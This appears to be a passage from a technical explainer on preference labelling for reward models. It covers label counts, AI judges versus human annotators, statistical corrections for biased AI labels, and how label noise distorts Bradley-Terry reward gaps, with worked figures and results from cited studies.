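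Using a single label per pair can favour the wrong model. Suppose people split 70/30 on a pair, and one model correctly predicts 70% while another predicts 100%. If the test records one person's choice as either 100% or 0% and measures the absolute error, the accurate model is off by 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 points on average. The overconfident model is off by only 30, so it scores better, and testing more pairs only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. With many labels per pair, the recorded share approaches 70% and the accurate model scores better. Squaring the errors also fixes the problem, even with one label per pair, because the accurate model then has an average error of 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.30. The best number of labels therefore depends partly on the formula used to score the models.

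The most recent results support this. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, looked for the smallest budget that could reliably separate a good model from a slightly worse one:

| Ratings | How models are scored | Smallest sufficient budget | Best number of labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Accuracy against the most common label | 5,000 labels | 40 |
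| Safety of chatbot conversations | Absolute error in the predicted shares | 1,000 labels | 100 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Accuracy against the most common label | 2,500 labels | 1 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Absolute error in the predicted shares | 1,000 labels | 20 |

Scoring by accuracy required 40 labels per item on the conversations but only one on the comments, so the scoring method doesn't explain all of the variation in how many labels are needed. In these simulations, each model also gives as many responses per item as the people do, so part of the benefit of more responses may come from averaging out the models' randomness. A reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time, so developers testing one might need fewer labels than the table shows.

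Pandita and colleagues also found that earlier studies had probably underestimated the necessary budgets because they treated every label as independent. In practice, one person judges many items, and someone unusually strict about toxicity is strict about all of them. Accounting for this dependence raised the smallest sufficient budget for accuracy on the toxicity data from 500 labels to 2,500.

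Ranking two models is easier than measuring how good either one is. The reward model in the example above was right 90% of the time but scored 76.4%, and adding more pairs would not correct that. To measure a model's accuracy, a developer needs some accurate labels. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* proposes buying a few expert labels and many crowd labels, and combining them in one statistical model. The resulting estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from the few expert labels alone.

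## Cheaper labels from AI models and from users

A skilled annotator's label costs $4.17, while a language model can compare two answers for a few cents and chatbot users will sometimes do it for free. But AI models can share each other's mistakes and users often miss factual errors, so developers still need some carefully collected human labels.

### How a language model labels a pair

The developer gives a language model the prompt, both answers and instructions for choosing between them. A model used this way is called a judge. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) builds the instructions from a description of the task, the customer's principles and a few worked examples. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has the judge score both answers together for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and prefer the one with the higher average. When the researchers tried scoring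 answers one at a time, similar answers often got the same score.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. Jin and colleagues therefore ask about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the scores. If a judge adds a point to whichever answer comes first, two answers that each deserve a 7 get 8 and 7 in one order and 7 and 8 in the other, so both average 7.5. Swapping the order doesn't remove a bias towards long answers, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

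The price of an AI label depends on how much text the judge reads and writes, which providers measure in tokens (pieces of words). Suppose a provider charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 then costs 1.35 cents per pair of responses. Showing it the two responses in both orders costs 2.7 cents, and doing so with five judges costs 13.5 cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes 5 cents for an AI label and 50 cents for a human one in a sample budget.

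### Testing AI judges against people

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, collected four human labels for each of 1,752 pairs of chatbot answers. Their annotators earned $16 an hour and took about three minutes per label, which comes to 80 cents. The researchers held out one annotator at a time and counted how often that person's choice matched the most common choice of the other three. They then gave AI judges and simpler methods the same test:

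| Who or what chose | Match with the most common choice of three people |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.2% |
| GPT-4 | 59.4% |
| Word overlap with a human-written answer | 60.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.2% |
| A held-out person | 67.0% |
| Best method for each kind of task, with GPT-4-Turbo | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, shown a human-written answer | 67.9% |
| Best method for each kind of task, with Llama-3.1-70B | 69.4% |

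The best automatic method beat the held-out person by 2.4 points, but the comparison favours the method because Lyu and colleagues chose the best one for each of 11 kinds of task on the same pairs they used to report the result. With 1,752 pairs, the margin of error is also about 2 points. A safer conclusion is that a good automatic judge in 2024 matched the majority about as often as one more annotator would have.

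The human rate is a low standard for a judge. Counting the words that each answer shares with a human-written one came within 7 points of it, even though this method cannot check whether an answer is true. The human rate also varied by task, from 59.5% on general questions asked without a source text to 74.3% on questions about numerical data, so developers should check a judge separately on each kind of prompt.

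Jin and colleagues compared three PhD students with six AI judges on 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. Any two students agreed on 77–80% of pairs, and any two judges on 90–96%. Agreement between a student and a judge ranged from 74% to 90% and averaged 83%. The researchers conclude that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. However, the answers came from 65 models, the largest of which had more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Agreement also varied by student, with one matching the judges 87% of the time on average and another only 78%.

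### Why agreement between AI judges is weak evidence

Two judges that are each 75% accurate can agree on anything from half of the pairs to all of them:

| Where the judges make their errors | Agreement between two judges | Accuracy of each | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same pair | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Independently | 62.5% | 75% | 84% |
| Always on the same pairs | 100% | 75% | 75% |

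The 62.5% comes from the fixed-answer formula, 0.75² + 0.25². Judges with identical errors always agree, so a developer who pays for a second one learns nothing from it. The individual judges are equally accurate in every row, but their majority vote becomes less accurate as agreement rises.

Human annotators can share biases, but AI judges are more likely to, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output. Agreement with people is therefore a better test of an AI judge than agreement with another model.

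The results from Jin and colleagues allow a rough check for errors that judges make and people don't. Under the fixed-answer model, the average agreement of 93% between judges implies that each is 96% accurate, and the students' 78% implies that each student is 88% accurate. If their errors were independent, a student and a judge would match on 85% of pairs. They actually matched on 83%, which implies that the judges are 94% accurate. The small gap between this and 96% could come from chance or from the students' option of calling a tie. The check therefore shows no sign that the judges on this test make many errors that people don't, but it can't detect errors that both share.

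### Sending selected pairs to people

Developers can let an AI judge label everything and pay people to correct only the doubtful labels. Xu and colleagues find these labels with a reward model:

1. An AI judge labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and calculate, for each pair, how far the "chosen" answer's score is ahead of the "rejected" one's.
3. They rank the pairs by this lead. A large lead means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data, and a negative lead means that it conflicts with them.
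4. People check a few pairs near the top, fewer than 0.1% of the total, to make sure that the judge has roughly understood the task.
5. The researchers reverse the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone. If large leads start at about +2, for example, they reverse labels with leads below −2.
6. People label pairs starting from that cutoff, where the AI judge's labels are least reliable.
7. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeat the process.

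Xu and colleagues report matching the quality of full human labelling on two preference datasets with 6–7% of the human effort. In a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, the size of Stiennon and colleagues', people would label about 4,500 pairs. At $4.17 per human label and 5 cents per AI label, the total would be about $22,000 plus the cost of retraining, instead of $270,000.

The method is good at finding labels that don't fit the rest, but less suited to finding mistakes that the AI judge makes consistently. If the judge nearly always prefers long answers, the reward model learns to reward length, and the wrong labels end up near the top of the ranking with large leads. Only the small check in step 4 covers that part of the ranking, and in a dataset of 64,832 pairs it covers fewer than 65 of them.

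In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) send each item to a fast AI model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the item is. They set the two uncertainty cutoffs so that the error rate will very probably stay below a chosen limit, and report 78.51% lower costs on standard labelling tasks. To give the same guarantee for preferences, a developer would need correct answers to count errors against, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data usually has no such "true label".

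### Correcting AI labels with a random human sample

People can find a judge's consistent mistakes if they label a random sample of pairs instead of only the suspicious ones. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs. On a random sample of 500 other pairs it does so 61% of the time, but people do so only 52% of the time. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the three figures:

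corrected share = people's share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in all pairs − judge's share in the sample)

With λ = 1, this gives 52 + (60 − 61) = 51%. The judge's 9-point bias towards long answers cancels out because both of the judge's figures include it. The large set of AI labels only adjusts for the possibility that the 500 pairs were unusual.

The AI labels help less than their number suggests. If the judge and people match on 80% of pairs, and each picks the longer answer about half the time, the correlation between their choices is 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.6. With the best value of λ, even an unlimited supply of AI labels makes 500 human labels only as informative as

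500 / (1 − 0.6²) = 781

If they match on 90% of pairs, the figure rises to about 1,390.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove a version of this limit for training models and get past it by tolerating some bias. When AI labels are plentiful, their best estimate is a mixture:

estimate = a × corrected estimate + (1 − a) × uncorrected AI estimate, where a = bias² / (bias² + variance of the corrected estimate)

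In the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the judge's bias is 9 points, a is 0.96, so the AI labels alone get almost no weight. If the bias is only 1 point, a is 0.24, because the correction would add more random error than the bias it removed.

During training, Frankel and colleagues apply the mixture to gradients, the adjustments that each batch of labels would make to the model, and keep updating the mixture's weights. They tested the method with an accurate source of AI labels and with a biased one, and both times the weights settled close to the best fixed values. They also report better results than earlier correction methods when human labels were scarce, although their largest experiments used a model with only 3 billion parameters. Small projects still face a difficulty, because the scarce human labels are also the only evidence of how biased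 the judge is. In the example, 500 pairs measure the bias with a standard error of 2 points, which is too large to distinguish a bias of 1 point from none.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combined people and AI judges

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million existing pairs from public datasets and looked for the ones worth training on. Their process had two stages, and people took part only in the first:

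1. Annotators label a "gold" set under strict rules. They look up facts with a search engine, use an AI model to run code, and follow guidelines for each pair that AI models wrote and people corrected.
2. AI judges label a "silver" set, and the researchers train a reward model on it.
3. They test this reward model on the gold pairs and look for new pairs that resemble its mistakes. Each gold pair that it gets wrong brings in eight similar ones, while a pair that it gets right with 90% confidence brings in one.
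4. Several AI judges label the new pairs, after seeing similar gold pairs with their human labels.
5. After eight rounds and about 1 million pairs, the second stage applies automatic checks to tens of millions more. One check keeps a pair if its original label matches the choice of a reward model trained only on gold labels, and also the choice of either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

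The researchers estimate that the human labels cost between $0.10 and $0.70 a pair, and that each took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. People produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, for perhaps $8,000 to $80,000. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so another team might have to spend more.

In tests on an early version of the dataset, training on 12 million more uncurated pairs didn't produce a better reward model than the one the researchers had started with. Even if the labels had been only 60% accurate, with independent errors, they would still have been as informative as 480,000 perfect labels under the (2p − 1)² rule. The most likely explanations are that the labels contained consistent mistakes, which don't average out, or that the pairs repeated what the model had already learned.

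An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of a curated mixture, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. People had checked only a small share of that mixture, so this result doesn't mean that 290,000 human labels are necessary or that AI labels are useless.

Other experiments measured the human contribution more directly. In the first round, filtering new pairs with AI judges raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar gold pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over unguided AI labelling. After eight rounds, filtering with human guidance gave a score of 79.0, compared with 74.2 for filtering without it and 72.2 for the original data.

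How people worked mattered as much as their involvement:

| How people labelled the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 |
| Read the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also saw guidelines for the pair | 72.1 |
| Also used search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

The researchers used a different set of pairs for each method, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from ordinary comparisons could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is much too large to be explained this way.

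### Votes from ordinary users

Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who type their own prompts, and a chatbot company can ask its customers to choose between two answers too. The votes are free apart from the cost of generating the second answer, and users know what they wanted from the prompt, while a paid annotator has to guess. But few users will spend five minutes checking an answer. The agreement rates from Chatbot Arena suggested that users were about 78% accurate, much less than the two experts.

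Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets, including two sets of Chatbot Arena votes. The two models trained on those votes came first and second on a benchmark of other Chatbot Arena votes, with 69.4% and 67.1%. But across seven benchmarks they averaged 61.7 and 62.5, while the model trained on the best dataset averaged 69.4. They did particularly badly on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small factual errors when the style of the answers varies. They scored 58.4 and 55.6, while models trained on most of the better datasets scored above 70. The weak RM-Bench scores fit the idea that users reward style, but the votes may also have covered too little maths and code.

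Careless users are hard to catch because each one judges answers to different prompts, so there is no second label to compare with theirs. Developers can instead look for patterns across a user's votes, such as always choosing the answer on the left or voting faster than anyone could read. Because the same models appear repeatedly, developers can also check a user's votes against the models' usual win rates. Suppose a user votes on ten comparisons between a strong model and a weaker one that it normally beats 90% of the time. A typical user has a 1.3% chance of preferring the weaker model four or more times, while someone who guesses has an 83% chance.

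If 5% of users guess and the developer removes everyone who crosses that threshold, about 77% of the people removed will be guessers. The rest will be ordinary users who happened to see several of the strong model's failures. In practice the test is less accurate, because some careful users prefer the weaker model's style, and their votes look the same as careless ones. Many users also vote too few times to be judged.

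### When AI labels can replace crowd labels

AI labels are a good substitute for human ones when someone can check the answer. Liu and colleagues found AI models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on maths and code, where many annotators lacked the expertise to judge the answers. Developers should still test the AI model doing the labelling on maths and code problems with known answers.

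The case is weaker when the label is supposed to record what people like. Liu and colleagues labelled their gold pairs again in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Who labelled the pairs again | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
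| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People beat AI judges by 6 points on objective questions and 13 on subjective ones. The combined methods do best, though the comparison favours them because the original annotators had also used AI tools.

Studies conflict on whether AI labels or human labels produce better models. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Mohta and colleagues, in which models trained on AI labels consistently did worse than those trained on human labels. Jin and colleagues found that chatbots trained on their AI-labelled pairs usually scored higher than those trained on a human-labelled Chinese dataset. But their dataset was 15 times larger and used different prompts, and AI judges did the scoring. AI judges have also improved since 2023, so neither study shows whether a current one could replace crowdsourced annotators.

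AI judges are a poor substitute for a varied group of people. If all pairs were alike, the judges' 93% agreement in Jin and colleagues' test would correspond to a 96/4 split and a Bradley-Terry score gap of 3.2. The students' 78% agreement would correspond to an 88/12 split and a gap of 2.0. A reward model trained on the judges' votes would therefore overestimate how much people agree. Liu and colleagues' annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. The researchers acknowledge that their rules may miss minority preferences.

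Developers therefore still need people to decide what counts as a good answer, to say what they prefer where tastes differ, and to judge specialist work that no available model handles reliably. They also need people to label a random sample of the pairs that AI judges have labelled, to measure the judges' mistakes. When the developer changes the judge or starts collecting a new kind of prompt, people have to label a new sample, because the old one measured mistakes by a different judge or on different prompts.

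## How label noise changes the reward model

Annotators, AI judges and users all get some preference labels wrong, and developers train the reward model on those labels along with the correct ones. The direction of the errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores, while errors that favour one kind of answer can make the worse answer score higher.

### Random errors shrink the gaps

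Suppose annotators reverse a random fraction e of their labels, for example by clicking the wrong button. If a share s of people prefer answer A, the share of labels favouring A is

recorded share = (1 − e) × s + e × (1 − s) = e + (1 − 2e) × s

If e is below 50%, the more popular answer still gets most of the labels, but its share moves closer to 50%, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a smaller score gap. In the flea example, 73% of people prefer summary B, which corresponds to a gap of 1. With e = 0.17, B gets 0.17 + 0.66 × 0.73 = 65% of the labels, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.63.

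| True gap | Learned gap, 5% reversed | Learned gap, 17% reversed | Learned gap, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.38 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 1.55 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited (everyone prefers the same answer) | 2.94 | 1.59 | 0.85 |

Label noise shrinks large reward gaps the most. With 17% of labels reversed, even a unanimous preference produces a gap of only log(0.83/0.17), or about 1.6, so the reward model scores an excellent answer too close to a good one. The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, the learned gaps sum to 1.26, but direct comparisons of A with C give 1.11. The reward model has only one score per answer, so it can't match both figures, and training produces a compromise between them.

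The effect of shrinking the score gaps depends on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-N, the developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and shrinking the gaps doesn't change which answer that is. But reinforcement learning weighs the score against a penalty for straying from the original model. If every gap shrinks to 0.63 of its size, a penalty setting of β = 0.05 has the same effect as 0.05 / 0.63 ≈ 0.08 would with the original gaps, so the final model changes less than the developer intended. Lowering β corrects the penalty's overall strength but doesn't restore the largest gaps.

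### Errors in one direction

Suppose careful annotators are evenly divided between a long answer and a short one, but 20% of labels come from people who don't read the answers. If those people guess at random, the long answer still gets 50% of the labels. If they always pick the longer answer, it gets 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60%, and the reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher than the short one.

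Now suppose only 40% of careful annotators prefer the long answer. If the other annotators guess, its share rises to 42% and the short answer stays ahead. If they always pick the longer answer, its share rises to 52% and the order reverses. This reversal happens on every pair where between 37.5% and 50% of careful annotators prefer the long answer.

When annotators share a habit that favors the worse answer, collecting more labels from them makes the problem worse. If 52% of 100 labels favor that answer, the margin of error is about 10 points, so either answer could be ahead. With 10,000 labels the margin is 1 point, and the data clearly support the wrong order. To correct the error, a developer needs labels from people who don't share the habit.

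The labels alone don't show whether the preference for longer answers is an error. If users share that preference, the reward model has learned it correctly.

A third kind of error becomes more common as the two answers get closer in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe it with the formula

P(label is right) = σ(k × true gap)

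where k measures how sensitive the annotator is to differences in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, annotators with k = 1 label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and annotators with k = 2 label 77.8% correctly. Doubling the spread of quality among the answers has the same effect as doubling k.

Errors of this kind harm the scores least because they multiply every gap by the same factor, k. At k = 0.5, gaps of 1 and 5 become 0.5 and 2.5, so the larger is still five times the smaller.

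### Why the formula needs some disagreement

The Bradley-Terry formula estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose it. Sun and colleagues justify this with a set of assumptions. Each answer has a fixed true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and always picks the answer with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the annotators' choices match the formula exactly. Under these assumptions, all disagreement comes from differences between annotators and none from careless mistakes. Score gaps are measured in units of the spread of the annotators' biases.

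If annotators always agree, their labels no longer set a scale for the reward model's scores, and a larger gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses always fits the labels better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for labels that also record how strong a preference is. If the scores already place every training pair at the right level, multiplying all the scores and the boundaries between levels by any number above 1 lowers the loss. No finite set of scores is best, so training needs a way to limit their size, such as stopping early or penalizing large values.

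A reward model can learn a large gap between two responses' scores even when people disagree about which response is better. Most pairs have only one label, and a large model trained for long enough may memorise each one. Because these pairs have no conflicting labels, the model can then keep lowering its loss by widening gaps that should have stayed small.

Pairs on which nearly everyone agrees are also poor evidence about the size of the reward gap. An error of one percentage point in the vote share changes the estimated gap by 0.04 near a 50/50 split, but by about 0.34 near 97/3. Close pairs therefore give more precise estimates of the gap, although annotators find them harder to judge.

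### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that annotators chose. If the model is right on a share q of pairs, the test labels are right on a share p, and their errors are independent, the two match with probability

measured accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

A reward model that is always right (q = 1) therefore scores only 83% against labels that are 83% accurate. Solving for q gives the model's actual accuracy:

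q = (measured accuracy + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

| Measured accuracy | Actual accuracy if labels are 78% accurate | If labels are 83% accurate | If labels are 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 73% | 69% |
| 70% | 86% | 80% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 88% | 81% |
| 80% | impossible | 95% | 88% |

The best of Liu and colleagues' comparison models matched 69.4% of Chatbot Arena votes. If those votes are 78% accurate, as the earlier estimate for Arena users suggests, the model was right about 85% of the time.

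But that model was trained on other Arena votes, so it may have learned the users' habits. When a reward model makes the same mistakes as the test labels, the score overstates the model's accuracy. A score above the ceiling means either that the labels are more accurate than the developer thought or that the model has learned the labels' errors.

When people disagree because their tastes differ, the best possible model always picks the more popular answer, and its score equals the average size of the majority. With 72% agreement between annotators, this maximum score could be anywhere from 72% to 83%, so a reward model that scores 72% may already be at the maximum or as much as 11 points below it. On the summarisation project's hardest pairs, where two researchers agreed about 65% of the time, the maximum is between 65% and 77%.

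A developer can raise the ceiling from 83% to 92% by using the majority of three independent labels for each test pair. This is much cheaper than relabelling the training data, because a test set needs far fewer pairs.

### What happened when researchers added errors

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed random labels in four public datasets and trained reward models on the results. HH-RLHF contains Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, UltraFeedback has AI labels, LMSYS consists of Chatbot Arena votes, and SafeRLHF is about safety. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept these shares of their best accuracy:

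| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are reversed. Their own figures show a larger effect, because a model that guesses is still right half the time. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. Keeping 95.4% would mean a small drop to 67%, but keeping 78.9% would mean a drop to 55%, which is close to guessing.

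The reversals also added to errors already in the labels. If 17% of the original labels were wrong, reversing 30% of all labels at random would leave about 37% wrong rather than 47%, because some reversals correct a mistake.

The (2p − 1)² rule for the value of a label explains the size of the losses fairly well. Reversing 30% of labels reduces the value of each one to (1 − 2 × 0.3)² = 0.16 of what it was, which is like halving the dataset 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data had improved accuracy by 2.4–4.7%, so the loss should be about 6–12%. The actual losses were 6–15%.

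By the same reasoning, random errors may have lowered accuracy only slightly in the summarisation project. Shen and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues' estimate that doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy. If 17% of the labels were randomly wrong, correcting them all would have had the same effect as using 2.3 times as much data, which would have added about 1.3 points.

As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula for random errors predicts. Models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS moved faster than the others. The researchers suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more errors to begin with. However, they found that its paired answers are much more alike than UltraFeedback's, so the true gaps between them may simply be smaller.

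Reversing 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback brought the predicted probabilities closer to the actual shares, reducing the average difference from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was probably overconfident, and the added errors made its scores less extreme. A smaller difference doesn't by itself mean a better reward model, because a model that predicts 50% for every pair would have a difference of zero.

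Sun and colleagues simulated the more realistic kind of error, which is more common on close pairs. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth, generated 40,000 labels from them, and varied the simulated annotators' sensitivity so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. They then trained some small networks with the Bradley-Terry loss and others to predict whether each answer was a winner or a loser, ignoring the pairing. They tested each network by using it to choose the best of 500 answers to each prompt and checking that answer's true score.

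Bradley-Terry did better than the classifier when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifier's results declined less. More than 10% of human labels are probably wrong, so the result seems to favour classification, but the simulated annotators had no shared habits. A classifier might also learn that answers to easy questions tend to be good, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

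### Estimates of noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab to estimate how many labels are wrong in five datasets. Cleanlab is a program that flags a label when it conflicts with a model's confident prediction for that item.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
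| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit posts) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are hard to believe as error rates. If 47.8% of SHP's labels were randomly wrong, a perfect reward model would score only 52% on them, and the same calculation gives 61% for HH-RLHF.

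A more likely explanation is that the method doesn't suit these datasets. Pan and colleagues' reward models score one answer at a time, and HH-RLHF has only about 160,000 training pairs, so the 321,600 samples are probably individual answers marked "chosen" or "rejected". A good answer can still lose to a better one, and a program given only the losing answer may reasonably predict that it won and flag a correct label as an error.

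The low figures are also uncertain. Cleanlab finds labels that don't fit the overall pattern, so it would miss a bias that runs through the whole dataset. UltraFeedback's 6.1% shows that the AI's labels are fairly predictable, but they could still be consistently wrong.

### The effect on the final model

Reinforcement learning can turn a small bias in the reward model into a large change in behaviour. In theory, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(gap / β). With β = 0.05 and the gap of 0.41 from the length example, the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one rise by a factor of about 3,300. Real training usually stops well before that point, but it moves in that direction.

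A reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs and still have such problems. Suppose it greatly overrates one kind of bad answer that makes up 1 in 200 of a model's outputs. Only about 1% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers measured accuracy by at most 1 point. But if best-of-N draws 500 answers to a prompt, there is a 92% chance that at least one is of this kind, and best-of-N will then pick one.

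A reward model's accuracy on one set of pairs may not carry over to another. Shen and colleagues found that more training data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, the extra data often made no difference and sometimes made the results worse.

The size of a reward model's mistakes matters too, since training rewards high scores. Afsharrad and colleagues compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one trained on graded labels. On RewardBench, the ordinary model made 433 mistakes, in which it scored the worse answer higher by an average of 3.8 points. The model trained on graded labels made 282, with an average lead of 0.5 points. They conclude that its mistakes are 87% less severe, but the size of a lead depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would cut its average lead by 90% without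 changing any of its choices. A fair comparison would divide each model's leads when it is wrong by its typical lead when it is right.

Pan and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF and used them to train two language models, once with an ordinary reward model and once with their own noise-tolerant one, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar answers. An AI judge then counted safe responses to prompts designed to get around the models' safety training:

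| Language model | Test | Safe with ordinary reward model | Safe with noise-tolerant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FFT | 21.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAN | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | HarmBench | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | FFT | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | DAN | 78.2% | 79.5% |

All six results improved, although the HarmBench test had only 2,000 prompts and some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The choice of language model mattered much more than the treatment of noise. Pan and colleagues didn't report a final model trained with the original labels, so the results don't show how much the errors reduced safety.

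### Softened labels

Instead of telling the reward model that B is better with certainty, a developer can set a target share t for B:

loss = −t × log σ(gap) − (1 − t) × log σ(−gap)

The loss is lowest when the gap equals log(t / (1 − t)), where t is the target, so scores no longer grow without limit. With a target of 95%, the best gap is 2.9.

When several people have judged a pair, their vote share can be the training target. If three of four prefer B, the target is 75%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. Training on that share is the same as training on all four labels separately, so it preserves the disagreement without assuming anything about its cause.

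Afsharrad and colleagues describe another version, in which the target depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the answer. For example, the targets could be 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, from the strongest preference to the weakest, which correspond to reward gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. The developer chooses the targets, so the reward model learns the developer's view of what "slightly better" means.

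Giving every label the same softened target prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't undo random errors and shrinks the reward gaps further. When annotators reverse 17% of labels, a true gap of 1 falls to 0.63, and targets of 90% and 10% reduce it to 0.50.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows that annotators reverse a fraction e of labels at random, the reward model can predict the recorded label instead of the true preference:

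loss = −log[e + (1 − 2e) × σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))]

With enough data, minimising the corrected loss recovers the true gap. If 65% of labels favour B and the error rate e is 0.17, the corrected loss is lowest at a gap of 1, instead of the 0.63 that minimises the ordinary loss. The correction also limits the influence of any one label. When a label contradicts a gap of 5, the ordinary loss is 5.0 and the corrected loss is 1.7.

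The method depends on having the right error rate. If the developer assumes 17% but the true rate is 10%, the model learns a gap of 1.27 when the true gap is 1. When the true gap is 3, annotators choose the better answer 86% of the time. The corrected formula can't produce a rate above 83%, so the learned gap grows without limit.

The correction does even more harm when annotators disagree because their tastes differ. If 83% of people really prefer B, the true reward gap is 1.6. With e set to 0.17, the method treats the other 17% as mistakes and estimates that everyone prefers B. An agreement rate can't rule out that the disagreement comes from taste.

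Pan and colleagues tested a correction of this type, along with many other methods, after reversing 20% of labels in three datasets. Their reward models predicted whether a single answer was good or bad:

| Method | Squared error, HelpSteer | Squared error, UltraFeedback | Squared error, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Loss correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
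| Best earlier method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Loss correction helped only a little. Squared error also makes it hard to tell whether any of these methods would choose better answers, because a method can lower its error just by making its predictions more extreme, without changing the order of any two answers. For example, with 20% of labels reversed, a model that correctly identifies every good answer but gives each an 80% chance of being good has a squared error of 0.04.

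### Graded labels

An annotator who says that B is "much better" gives more information than one who only picks B. Afsharrad and colleagues use this by learning boundaries on the scale of score gaps. Suppose the boundaries for a preference for B are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones for A. A gap between 0.5 and 1.5 then counts as "slightly better", and a gap above 3 as "much better". Annotators don't apply the boundaries perfectly, so a pair with a gap of 1 in B's favour gets each label with some probability:

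| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| A is better, at any strength | 18% |
| About equal | 20% |
| B is slightly better | 24% |
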